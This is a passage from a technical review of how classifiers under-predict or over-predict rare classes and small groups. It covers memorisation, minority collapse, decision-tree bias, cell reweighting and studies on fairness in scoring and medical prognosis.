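A rough count of the examples each model must memorise shows how the majority fraction drives the result. The average of the 100 core features indicates the wrong label for about 16% of examples, while the average of the spurious features almost always indicates the correct attribute. A model that uses only the spurious features therefore has to memorise the examples where attribute and label disagree, while one that uses only the core features has to memorise those whose core features are too noisy to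 indicate the right label.

| Training set | To memorise, using spurious features | To memorise, using core features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 majority, 300 minority | 300 | about 476 |
| 1,500 majority, 1,500 minority | 1,500 | about 476 |
| 300 majority, 300 minority | 300 | about 95 |

In the first row, a model has fewer examples to memorise if it relies on the spurious features, while in the other two it has fewer if it relies on the core features. The last row has exactly as many minority examples as the first, but fewer majority examples. Discarding majority examples can help because it removes noisy cases that a model using core features would otherwise have to memorise. By this count, relying on the core features requires less memorisation once the minority makes up more than about 16% of the data.

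The simulations supported this reasoning. At a majority fraction of 90%, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the cells were the same size, the large models did better than all the small ones. Large models did worse than small ones only if the spurious features were also at least as informative as the core ones.

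A simplified linear model turns the count into a proof. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number N of pure noise features. When N is large, the noise of any two examples is almost uncorrelated, so the model can add weight along one example's noise and change its score for that example alone. This is what memorising means here, and each memorised example makes the weights longer. Logistic regression on data that a linear rule can separate ends up, after scaling, at the separating rule with the shortest weights, with or without reweighting, which is why weights lose their effect in such models. Sagawa and colleagues then bound the squared length of the weights for each strategy:

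$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The γs are constants, and σ²_noise is the size of the noise vectors. If the model relies on the spurious feature, the length of its weight vector grows with the number of minority examples, and if it relies on the core feature, the length grows with the size of the whole training set. When the minority is small enough, the spurious rule has the shorter weight vector, and training ends up close to that rule.

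The main theorem also covers rules that mix the two features. If the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and the spurious feature is very clean, a sufficiently overparameterised model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst cell. Without the noise features, a reweighted model in a comparable setting misclassifies less than a quarter. The theorem requires a far more extreme imbalance than the simulations, where a 90% majority was enough to produce the effect.

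Sagawa and colleagues point out that their explanation assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core one. A model could also favour the spurious feature because the core one is more complicated, as a bird's shape is more complicated than the colour of its background. In that case the number of memorised examples would be the wrong explanation, even if the outcome looked the same.

### Memorising a rare class without any spurious feature

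A later paper, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, finds a similar effect in ordinary class imbalance, with no spurious attribute. It studies the max-margin (widest-gap) classifier on two classes with Gaussian features. Its main example has 10,000 cases, 15% of them in the minority, and 4,000 features, enough for a linear rule to separate the training classes perfectly.

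A case's score is its distance from the boundary, positive on the minority's side. On new cases, each class's scores follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. On the training cases, the scores follow the same curves, except that training has pushed every case that would have fallen in or near the overlap out to the edge of the gap. The theory limits the average squared push, and the limit is looser when there are more features per example. Pushing the minority's cases adds little to this average because there are few of them, so the widest gap comes from a boundary that lies too close to the minority. In the example, more than half of the minority's training cases sit exactly at the edge of the gap.

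The theory's equations can be solved for this example, and the results can be set beside the most accurate possible classifier from the formula of Leino and colleagues:

| | Minority recall | Majority cases misclassified | Share labelled minority | Underestimation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 90% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 0.97 |
| Max-margin classifier | 75% | 3.1% | 13.9% | 0.93 |
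| Max-margin, boundary shifted | 90% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 1.48 |

Memorisation lowers the minority's recall by 15 points but barely changes its underestimation score, because false positives more than double and offset most of the missed cases.

The last row shows the effect of a larger margin for the minority, set so that both classes have the same error rate. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* proves that this adjustment moves the boundary without turning it, which is equivalent to moving the cut-off. It restores the minority's recall but cannot undo the rest of the overfitting. A classifier with perfect knowledge of the two classes could have an error rate of about 4% on each, but the memorising classifier can get no lower than about 10%, because 10,000 noisy cases do not determine the boundary's direction well in 4,000 dimensions.

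Training scores piled up in the same way on real data. The paper fitted classifiers to gene-activity measurements from blood cells, to features a network had extracted from photographs of dogs and deer, and to features of film reviews, with minorities of 20%, 10% and 2%. In all three datasets, accuracy fell more for the minority than for the majority between training and test cases.

### When a larger model helps the minority

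Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider a minority and a majority whose outcomes follow different patterns:

$$y=\beta_0^\top x+\varepsilon\ \ \text{(minority)},\qquad y=\beta_1^\top x+\varepsilon\ \ \text{(majority)}$$

The features x have the same distribution in both groups, and the model does not know which group an example comes from. It passes x through N fixed random functions, much like a neural network with one untrained layer, and fits a linear regression to the results. If N is larger than the number of examples, the regression uses the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest coefficients. Increasing N beyond that point reduced the minority's squared error or kept it stable.

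The main difference is in the assumptions about features. In Sagawa and colleagues' work, a core rule works for every group, while a shortcut works only for the majority. A large model can drop the core rule, use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. In Maity and colleagues' setting, the features carry no information about group membership, so there is no shortcut, and no single rule works for both groups. Extra capacity therefore cannot lead the model to replace a good rule with a bad one. A control experiment by Sagawa and colleagues supports this reading. When they replaced the spurious features in their synthetic data with noise, an overparameterised model achieved the lowest worst-group error.

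The training objectives also differ. Maity and colleagues analyse plain ERM, while Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size did harm only with the reweighted loss. Pham and colleagues tested several network architectures and initialisation methods, and according to Maity and colleagues' summary, larger networks did at least as well on the worst group in every case. This is consistent with the ERM results on CelebA, where worst-group error was high at every size.

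The minority's error can still be high after an improvement. Suppose there were unlimited data and the features had equal variance and no correlation. The best single linear rule would be an average of the two groups' patterns, weighted by group size. If the majority is 80% of the data, the minority's squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 times the squared distance between the patterns, and the majority's is 0.2² = 0.04 times the same squared distance, so the minority's is 16 times as large. This part of the error arises because one rule has to fit two different patterns, and more capacity can't remove it unless some feature distinguishes the groups.

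The result also depends on the kind of model. Maity and colleagues first analysed ordinary linear regression and found that overparameterisation made the minority's predictions worse when the signal was strong compared with the noise. They judged this model inadequate because it disagreed with experiments on neural networks, and switched to random features. That is a reasonable way to look for a useful theory, but the theory's agreement with those experiments is therefore not independent evidence. Squared error also doesn't show the direction of the errors, as with the ridge regressions of Subramonian and colleagues.

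### Weak features and skewed predictions at a 50% base rate

Too many features and too few examples can skew a classifier even when the classes are equally common. Leino and colleagues showed this with synthetic data split evenly between two classes. Each class had one strong feature pointing towards it. The remaining features all pointed weakly towards the positive class, because their averages differed only slightly between the classes and they were very noisy.

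An ideal classifier gives weak features small coefficients. Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples made these coefficients too large. The error was greatest when the features were noisy, and it shrank as the training set grew.

Small errors in the coefficients add up when there are many weak features. Suppose there are 256 such features, each averaging 0.5 over all cases, and each coefficient is too high by 0.01. Together these errors add 256 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.28 to the average log-odds of a positive. A case that should have a probability of 50% then gets 78%, unless the intercept falls by the same amount. In fully converged logistic regression the intercept does compensate, because the average prediction matches the base rate. Leino and colleagues accordingly attribute the skew to classifiers that are still far from convergence.

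In one of their tests, with 1,000 weak features, the share of cases the classifier labelled positive was 24 percentage points too high. The skew depended on the algorithm as well as the data. Logistic regression had a smaller skew, and in fewer settings, when fitted with L-BFGS, a method that uses information about the curvature of the loss. A support vector machine had little skew with its usual solver, but as much as logistic regression when trained with stochastic gradient descent.

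To check the explanation, they removed weak features from trained models and kept only the most influential ones for each class. Some of the results were as follows, with skew meaning the excess share of cases that the model assigned to the larger class, in percentage points:

| Data | Larger class | Skew before | Skew after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" label | 50.4% | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
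| CIFAR-10, birds and frogs | 50.0% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Prostate cancer | 51.0% | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Colon cancer | 64.5% | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |

Some of the reduction in skew was to be expected, because the procedure chose the number of features that gave the least skew. The gains in accuracy are more convincing, since correcting an unavoidable skew would have made the classifiers less accurate. The procedure achieved almost nothing on the colon data.

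The number of features pointing towards each class is a poor guide to the size of the skew. In the CelebA network, only 50.2% pointed towards the larger class, so the strength of the features must matter too. Leino and colleagues observe that more features often point towards the more common class. In that case, weak features would add to the under-prediction of the rare class. If most weak features pointed towards the rare class instead, the same mechanism would make the classifier over-predict it.

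### Rare classes that merge with each other

Minority collapse works in almost the opposite way to memorisation, though the two are sometimes grouped together. The last layer of a classification network holds one list of weights, or direction, for each class. The network compares an example's features with each direction and predicts the class that matches best. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* studies these directions with a simplified model that treats the features reaching the last layer as free variables. The model limits only the total size of the features and the total size of the directions.

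If all classes are equally common, the directions spread as far apart as possible, at equal angles. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. As some classes become rarer, their directions move closer together. Above a certain ratio of majority to minority examples, they coincide, and the network gives all the rare classes the same probability for any input. This happens because majority examples dominate the loss, so using the limited size of the weights to separate common classes reduces the loss more than using it to separate rare ones.

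The paper proves that the directions of the rare classes converge as the ratio goes to infinity, and finds by computation that they merge at a finite ratio. Its experiments used two types of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing pictures, with three, five or seven of the ten classes kept common. The rare classes' directions merged in every experiment once the ratio was large enough. In another test, only the common classes grew, while the rare classes stayed at five or six images each. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, accuracy on the rare classes had fallen.

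A network in minority collapse cannot label its own rare training examples correctly, so it cannot reach zero training error. The limit on the size of its weights, which in practice comes from weight decay, prevents it from memorising those examples. A tighter limit lowers the imbalance ratio at which the collapse begins. Minority collapse therefore fits better with the loss and simplicity accounts than with the memorisation view.

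It also explains little about yes-or-no classifiers, because the merging happens between rare classes and so requires at least two of them. A network could confuse three rare diseases with each other and still label the right share of patients as having one of the three.

### Fully grown trees that over-predict the minority

Memorisation can even produce too many minority labels. Phelps and colleagues studied fully grown decision trees, which memorise their training sets completely and can over-predict the minority because of how they choose their splits.

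The simplest case has n training examples, only one of them positive, and features that are unrelated to the label and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A tree isolates the positive by splitting halfway between it and its neighbours. If the positive has neighbours on both sides, its region covers half of each gap, which averages 1/(n + 1) of the range, slightly less than the true share of 1/n. If the positive has the highest or lowest value, one split isolates it, and its region covers half of one gap plus everything out to the end of the range. This averages 1.5/(n + 1), which is more than the true share.

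With one feature, the two errors cancel exactly. With several, the algorithm looks for the split that separates the classes best, so it always chooses a feature on which the positive is an extreme value if there is one. With m features, the expected share of new cases that the tree labels positive is

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}\left[3-\left(\frac{n-2}{n}\right)^{m}\right]$$

For ten examples, the true share is 10%. The formula gives 10.0% with one feature, 10.7% with two and 13.1% with ten, so the over-prediction grows with the number of features to choose from.

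The proof assumes that every split in a tree uses the same feature. When Phelps and colleagues dropped that restriction in simulations with ten examples and two features, the share rose from 10.7% to 11.8%. They also tried data sets of 100 to 10,000 examples with between 5 and 2,000 positives. The excess was often below 1% under the restriction, but ordinary trees over-predicted positives by at least 10% in every configuration.

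The effect persists when features carry some information. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* reports simulations with a million training examples and ten features related to the label. The excess was 0.1% when the classes were almost balanced, and grew to 11% when positives made up 16% of cases and 23% when they made up 2%. It then fell to 16% when positives made up 0.2% of cases. The excess also depended on the distribution of the features, and never went above 4% when they were normally distributed.

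A classifier can over-predict a class and still miss most of its members. In the example with ten features, the tree's positive region has no connection with where new positives occur, so its recall is only 0.13. This fits the memorisation account, since the tree has memorised the minority and learned nothing about it. But its underestimation score is 1.31, which means it over-predicts the minority rather than under-predicting it.

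Phelps and colleagues also describe a case where the bias usually goes the other way, against the minority. A single feature fully determines the label, and every case above a threshold of 0.5 is positive. The tree puts its boundary halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive in the training data. With 95 negatives spread between 0 and 0.5 and 5 positives between 0.5 and 1, the highest negative is usually much closer to the threshold than the lowest positive. The expected boundary is therefore 0.54, and the tree misses about 8% of positives. King and Zeng gave the same reason for the low intercept in logistic regression.

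However, if the 5 positives all lie between 0.95 and 1, they are packed more tightly than the negatives. The boundary then falls slightly below the true threshold, and the tree labels about 2% too many cases positive, even though the classes are as imbalanced as before. The direction of the error depends on which class is more thinly spread near the boundary, and that is not always the rare class.

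These results refute the claim that imbalance always favours the majority, at least for trees. When positives are rare, a tree pruned to a single leaf labels every case negative, but the same algorithm can label too many cases positive if it runs until every leaf is pure. The results do not show that imbalance always favours the minority. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* compared random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, on records of forest fires in Alberta, where fires occurred in 0.06% of the training cases. Some versions predicted more fires than occurred and others far fewer, depending on the software package and on how many features the algorithm considered at each split.

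## What happens when a rare class meets a rare group

Among the 10,000 loan applicants, one in ten is positive and one in ten belongs to group B, so only one in a hundred is both. Classifiers often miss a larger share of the positives in a rare group than either imbalance alone would suggest. The loss, simplicity and memorisation accounts explain this by the small number of these positives, while the cut-off account explains it by how rare positives are within the group and how poorly the features identify them.

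### How much weight the cell gets

A developer can change the equal weights that ERM gives to all examples, but the effect on B's positives depends on what the developer balances:

| Weighting | A, negative | A, positive | B, negative | B, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Classes balanced | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Groups balanced | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| All four cells balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

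Balancing the classes gives positives half of the total weight, but 90% of the positives are in A, so B's positives get only 5% of the total. Balancing the groups also leaves them with 5%, because 90% of B is negative. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) reports a similar problem with photographs. In one image collection, some attributes within each class were still far more common than others after the classes were balanced. According to the paper, balancing every attribute is impossible because attributes combine in too many ways.

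A well-known scheme from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, has a different aim. It weights the examples so that group and label become statistically independent. An example from group s with label y gets the weight

$$W(s,y)=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

The weight for each combination of group and class is the share of the data it would have if group and class were independent, divided by the share it actually has. In one worked example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and four of the men and two of the women succeed. Successful women would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data under independence but are only 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. The weights are 0.67 for unsuccessful women, 0.75 for successful men and 2 for the one unsuccessful man. After weighting, the success rate is 60% for both sexes.

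In the loan data, group and label are independent, so every weight is 1 and B's positives stay at 1% of the loss. The scheme does more for a cell that is rarer than independence implies. In CelebA, 42% of the images show men and 15% show blond people, so blond men would make up 6.3% of the data if the two were independent. They make up only 1%, so each image of a blond man would get a weight of about 6.

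The same weights can harm a small group whose base rate is high. If 30% of B and 10% of A were positive, the overall rate would be 12% and each positive in B would get a weight of 0.4. The overall rate lies close to the larger group's rate, so most of the adjustment falls on the smaller group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found this kind of harm in logistic regression. Reweighting raised the share of missed positives in the group with the higher base rate by 6.1 percentage points when that group was the minority and by 2.0 points when it was the majority.

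### Why the two shortages compound

The simplest reason is that there are fewer examples to learn from. If half of the 10,000 applicants were positive and half belonged to B, B would have 2,500 positives. Cutting either share to 10% leaves 500, and cutting both leaves 100. The variance of an average estimated from n examples is proportional to 1/n, so one imbalance multiplies it by 5 and both together multiply it by 25. In absolute terms, each imbalance alone adds 4 times the original variance, while both together add 24 times, which is three times the sum of the separate increases. In relative terms there is no excess, since 25 is 5 times 5. Any claim that the joint effect exceeds the separate effects combined should therefore specify the scale.

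A second reason concerns the cut-off. A model that has learned little about group B separates its positives and negatives poorly, much as if the distance D between the classes were smaller for that group. As long as the probabilities stay calibrated, the formula from Leino and colleagues gives these underestimation scores:

| Share of the group that is positive | Well-learned group (D = 2) | Poorly learned group (D = 1) |
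|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.05 | 1.19 |

Compared with a well-learned group that is half positive, a group loses 14% of its positive labels when only the class is rare, none when the group is only poorly learned, and 56% when both are true. On any scale, the combined loss is larger than the two separate effects would predict.

The error changes direction in the last row. When a model has little information about a case, it predicts the most common label among the cases it treats as similar. It therefore predicts too few positives where positives are rare and too many where they are common.

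One way to tell the accounts apart is to shrink B from 1,000 members to 200 while keeping its 100 positives. The cell would still make up about 1% of the data. If the loss account is right, the classifier would neglect the cell much as before, with A's default label, negative, spreading to B. If the cut-off account is right, the shortfall would disappear, because half of B would now be positive.

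A third reason applies even with unlimited data. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) analyses a single decision boundary shared by two groups. When B's positives, or B as a whole, make up a small part of the data, the boundary mainly fits the rest of the data, and the classifier labels a smaller region positive. In the paper's theory, B's recall falls further than A's if the lost strip contains a larger share of B's positives than of A's.

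A small example shows why that condition matters. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 in every cell and averages 2 for A's positives and 1 for B's. Moving the boundary from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers recall by 15 points in A and 19 points in B. Moving it from 2.0 to 2.5 lowers recall by 19 points in A but only 9 in B, because at 2.0 the classifier already misses most of B's positives. The theory compares each imbalance with its own balanced reference case, so it gives no formula for their joint effect.

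### Experiments that vary both ratios

With their simulated university applicants, Blanzeisky and Cunningham varied the share of positives from 10% to 30% and a second quantity, which they call feature incidence, from 10% to 50%. They tuned each model for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives classified correctly. Their heatmaps of the underestimation score show the largest shortfall where both quantities are lowest.

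The meaning of the second axis is uncertain. Blanzeisky and Cunningham write it as P(Y=1|S=0), the base rate in the disadvantaged group, but they also describe the two groups as equally large. The overall share of positives must then be the average of the two base rates. If that share were 10% and the disadvantaged group's base rate were 50%, the favoured group's base rate would be −30%, which is impossible. They may have meant the disadvantaged group's share of the applicants, which would fit their conclusion that the shortfall grows when a category is under-represented.

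On that reading, the disadvantaged group would have at most about 50 positives in the most extreme setting, where there are 5,000 applicants and both shares are 10%. About 35 of these would be used for training and 15 for testing, so changing a single test label would move the score by about 0.07. Taking the median of twenty runs reduces this noise.

Because the data are simulated, past discrimination in real records cannot explain the pattern. But the grid does not separate the effect of the class's rarity from the effect of having few examples, because increasing either imbalance reduces the number of positive examples in the group. Tuning for balanced accuracy changes a model's settings but leaves scikit-learn's cut-off at 0.5, which can still suppress predictions of the rare class. The dark corner does not show that the two imbalances interact, since two independent effects would also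 be strongest where both imbalances are greatest.

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) controlled the ratios more tightly but varied only one at a time. They drew samples of 1,100 people from the Adult records and varied the share with high incomes from 1% to 99%, keeping women at 50%. Then they varied the share of women over the same range, keeping high incomes at 50%. They repeated each test 50 times. The table shows some of the results as G-means, the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly.

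| High incomes | Women | Logistic regression | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.781 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.428 | 0.538 | 0.446 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.742 |

Making high incomes rare lowered the scores greatly, while making women rare lowered them little or not at all. These scores cover everyone in the test set, however, so they tend to understate any effect of making women rare. With women at 10%, a test set of 363 people contains about 18 high-income women, and a model that missed all of them would lose only a tenth of its overall recall. Brzezinski and colleagues also measured several gaps between men and women, such as the difference in recall, and these changed much less with the share of women than with the share of high incomes.

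Naive Bayes did not follow the pattern. With high incomes at 1%, it found 86% of them on average. Its G-mean of 0.50 implies that it classified only about 30% of the negatives correctly, so it was labelling most people as high earners.

Testing the joint effect would require a fourth row, with both shares at 10%, and separate scores for women. Brzezinski and colleagues did not run that combination, and Blanzeisky and Cunningham's heatmaps do not give a numerical estimate of the interaction. The evidence therefore does not show whether the joint effect is larger than the two separate effects combined, although there are good theoretical reasons to expect that it is on an absolute scale.

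### Top-scoring English learners

In the science tests that Wang and colleagues studied, top-scoring answers by English learners are a real cell of this kind. On the median question, only 3.8% of English learners' answers earned the top score. Many questions have about 200 answers from English learners, and about 60% of those questions have ten or fewer top-scoring answers from them, which is too few to both train a model and test it reliably.

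Wang and colleagues therefore took five questions with about 200,000 short answers each and trained their scoring model on only 1% of the usual training set. This left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners for training, but hundreds of thousands of answers overall for large test sets. The scoring model was BERT, a language model that they trained further on the scored answers.

They suspect that such a model scores fluent pupils' phrasing as if it were knowledge of science. In support, they found that a simple classifier using BERT's internal representation could often tell whether an English learner had written an answer, even among answers with the same score. Its performance was 0.79 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The text therefore contains information about the group, but this does not prove that the scoring model uses it.

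Their remedy, BRIDGE, creates new examples for the cell. A large language model takes the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a fluent pupil and rewrites it in the style of an English learner. A second model then discards answers that do not look like a real pupil's work. Wang and colleagues compared 20 of these synthetic answers with 20 copies of existing answers from the cell, 20 paraphrases of them and 20 additional real ones. The averages over the five questions are as follows, where amplification is the amount by which the model widens the gap in top scores:

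| Added to the training set | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0119 |
| 20 copies | 0.0117 |
| 20 paraphrases | 0.0131 |
| 20 real answers | 0.0090 |
| 20 BRIDGE answers | 0.0067 |

Every method added the same number of examples, so each raised the cell's weight in the loss equally. The copies made almost no difference on average, while the real and BRIDGE answers reduced amplification. This is evidence against a pure loss account, in which weight alone would restore the predictions. Reducing amplification apparently required more varied examples, as the memorisation account implies.

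The differences are not large compared with the variation between training runs. On one question, amplification was higher with every method than with no additions. Wang and colleagues report statistically significant improvements from BRIDGE mainly on the questions where the initial bias was larger. Amplification also combines errors in both groups, so it can be positive when the model gives English learners the right number of top scores but gives fluent pupils too many.

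### Missed deaths among hospital patients

In medicine, a model can fail to predict deaths when they are rare and the patients belong to a small group. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) examined a neural network that predicts deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. About 13.5% of the patients in the training data died and 9.6% were Black, so Black patients who died made up roughly 1.3% of the data.

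The network's recall for deaths was 0.61 overall but 0.50 for Black patients. Afrose and colleagues conclude that accuracy is especially low for patients who belong to both a small group and the rare class. Their other results show that small group size alone does not explain the low accuracy. Recall for Hispanic patients, also a minority, was 0.83. A different network, which predicted deaths within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis, had higher recall for Black patients (0.74) than for Hispanic patients (0.61). It performed about equally well for both sexes, even though men made up only 0.6% of the breast cancer data.

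A network can have low recall and still predict too many deaths. The underestimation score equals recall divided by precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, so a score above 1 means over-prediction. In the hospital data, overall precision was 0.40, which gives a score of about 1.5. For Black patients, the reported figures imply a precision of about 0.32 and a score of about 1.6. The network predicted too many deaths among these patients while missing half of those that occurred. It failed to identify the right patients, and more positive labels alone would not solve that. For patients under 30, precision was only 0.09 and recall was at least 0.51, so the network predicted at least five times as many deaths as occurred. Over-prediction was possible even though deaths were rare because Afrose and colleagues had chosen the cut-off to serve the rare class.

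The breast cancer data also show that the default label depends on the group. Overall, 12.7% of patients died within five years, but nearly 60% of those aged 90 or over did. In this small group, the network correctly classified 91% of the deaths but only 50% of the survivors. Its precision for deaths was 0.75, so it predicted about 1.2 times as many deaths as occurred. The network had learned to associate that age with death, so its default for these patients was death, even though most patients overall survived.

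In lung cancer, by contrast, the rare outcome is surviving for five years. The network identified every survivor under 30 but missed 40% of those aged 80 to 89 and 70% of those aged 90 or over.

### Corrections aimed at the whole class

Balancing the classes may do little for the smallest group, because it leaves each group's share of the rare class unchanged. Afrose and colleagues tested this on the breast cancer data by giving each death a weight of 3.94 and each survivor 0.57. The reweighted network performed almost the same as the original for Asian patients and for patients in their forties.

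Raising the weight only for deaths in one chosen group increased recall for deaths from 0.617 to 0.802 among Asian patients and from 0.577 to 0.763 among patients in their forties. The main technique, double prioritised bias correction, works nearly the same way but copies the chosen cases instead of weighting them. It trains a series of models with up to 19 added copies of each case, recalibrates their probabilities, chooses a cut-off, and selects the model that performs best overall and on the rare class in the chosen group. The hospital uses that model only for patients from that group. This method raised recall for deaths in hospital among patients aged 90 or over from 0.51 to 0.66.

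Recalibration may explain part of the contrast. The class weights multiply everyone's predicted odds of death by about 3.94/0.57, or 6.9. If Afrose and colleagues recalibrated the class-weighted model too, they would have undone most of that change. Extra weight on one group's deaths raises the predicted odds for that group in particular. This works much like a lower cut-off for its members and is likely to cause more false alarms. For patients under 30, the technique increased errors on survivors enough to lower balanced accuracy.

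A model can raise its predictions for a group more precisely when it can identify the group's members, and the results are consistent with this. The model prepared for a group gave that group the highest recall in five of six comparisons on the breast cancer data, which include race and age, but in only three of six on the hospital data, which include neither.

Afrose and colleagues also tried separate cut-offs without retraining. These made little difference to large groups and worsened results for small ones, probably because a few hundred validation cases are too few to choose a cut-off reliably. The test therefore does not rule out the cut-off account.

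Class-wide corrections can also make it harder to notice that a classifier does badly on a small group. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, built 16 two-class data sets whose rare class consisted of several subgroups, each half the size of the one before. With four subgroups, for example, the largest would make up 53% of the rare class and the smallest 7%. They trained random forests and examined how closely the overall score tracked the score for each subgroup.

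The study used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. Across the data sets, the overall AUC correlated at 0.975 with the AUC for the largest subgroup but only 0.548 with that for the smallest. After standard corrections such as reweighting or duplicating examples of the rare class, the gap between the two correlations widened from about 0.44 to 0.70, nearly all of it because the correlation for the smallest subgroup fell.

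These results concern evaluation, and a lower correlation does not mean a lower score. Bellinger and colleagues say only that the corrections may reduce performance on the smallest subgroup. They used one type of classifier on data they had rearranged. They also found that subgroup size did not always determine performance. In some data sets, the smallest subgroup was easy to recognise because it lay far from the majority class, and it scored better than larger ones.

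In their experiments, the subgroups were known in advance. In practice, a rare cell may have no label that a developer could use to give it more weight. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) describes data in which rare-class cases are missing mainly from certain feature ranges, more often than their natural frequency would explain. Models tend to overfit the majority in those ranges, and counting the classes would not reveal the problem.

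In *Fair-Net*, Datta and Swamidass (2021) studied demographic groups in the Adult records. A neural network trained with balanced classes did well on the larger groups but had a lower F-measure, which combines recall and precision, for Black people. Class imbalance was greatest among Black women, with 14.7 low earners for every high earner, compared with 3 in the whole data set.

Part of that drop may come from the F-measure itself. If a classifier had a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both populations, its F-measure would be 0.67 at a negative-to-positive ratio of 3 to 1 but only 0.34 at 14.7 to 1. Comparing different models on the same group is fairer. Datta and Swamidass did this with their network, Fair-Net, which balances the classes within each group and, in one version, gives each group an output branch with six parameters. Fair-Net achieved a higher F-measure than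 the class-balanced network for Black men and Black women, so some of the shortfall was avoidable.

Fully separate networks for each group did poorly on the small groups because they had too few training examples. Afrose and colleagues found that a model trained only on one group's patients, such as Black patients, was worse than the original model on almost every measure. In both studies, training on everyone's records and adding a modest adjustment for the group gave better results.

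## Whether weighting the loss restores minority predictions

If a classifier under-predicts a minority because the majority makes up most of the loss, giving minority examples more weight should restore the missing predictions. Weighting often increases minority predictions, but that alone doesn't confirm this explanation, because in a model that fits the data well, weighting has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold. In a network flexible enough to fit every training example, weighting may have no lasting effect.

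### The equivalence of weights and cut-offs

Take a set of applicants who have identical features and a true probability p of being positive. If training multiplies the loss on positives by w, a predicted probability of q gives these applicants an expected loss of

$$-w\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope is zero when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight therefore multiplies the odds. The classifier labels these applicants positive when q is above 0.5, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + w). With w = 9, the usual cut-off of 0.5 acts like a cut-off of 0.1 on the original probability. If 10% of applicants are positive, a weight of 9 also makes the two classes count equally. In general, weights that balance the classes move the effective cut-off to the base rate.

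Weighting minority cases by w changes a case's predicted minority probability from p to q. A higher p always gives a higher q, so the ranking of cases stays the same. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) point out in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* that the weighted and unweighted models therefore offer the same combinations of precision and recall, at different cut-offs. A developer can also recover p from q with the formula p = q/(q + w(1 − q)).

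This makes a successful weighting experiment hard to interpret, because a weight of 9 also brings back positives that only the cut-off had suppressed.

Balancing weights can also overshoot. For a base rate of 10% and classes two standard deviations apart, the Gaussian formula from Leino and colleagues gives these results:

| Weight on positives | Equivalent cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Share labelled positive | Underestimation score |
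|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 1.8% | 6.2% | 0.62 |
| 2.15 | 0.32 | 61% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 84% | 15.9% | 22.7% | 2.27 |

A weight of about 2 restores the right number of positive labels, while the balancing weight of 9 produces more than twice that number. Studies of weighting rarely report this because they usually test models on equal numbers of each class or average the accuracies of the classes, and 9 is the correct weight by those standards.

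Multiplying the loss for everyone in group B by 9 scales both terms of the expected loss equally, so the best prediction for B's members is still p. With enough data and a model that can represent both groups, balancing the groups therefore doesn't change the predictions. A weight moves B's cut-off only if it differs between B's positives and negatives, as weights on cells do.

### Weights in models that are too simple

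When a model cannot fit the data, weights influence where it makes errors. For example, 10% of the 9,000 applicants in A and 30% of the 1,000 in B were positive, so the model with no information about group membership predicted 12% for everyone. If each member of B counts nine times, it predicts 20%. B's shortfall narrows from 18 points to 10, but the predictions for A are now 10 points too high.

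Sakho and colleagues studied decision trees with a limited number of levels. They assumed unlimited data and a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a probability of αx + β that a case is positive. An unweighted tree first splits at x = 0.5. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, 15% of cases are positive, and weights that balance the classes move that split to 0.43. Both trees still lie on the same precision-recall curve. Because the probability rises with x, any cut-off on either tree labels everything above some value of x positive, and precision and recall depend only on that value.

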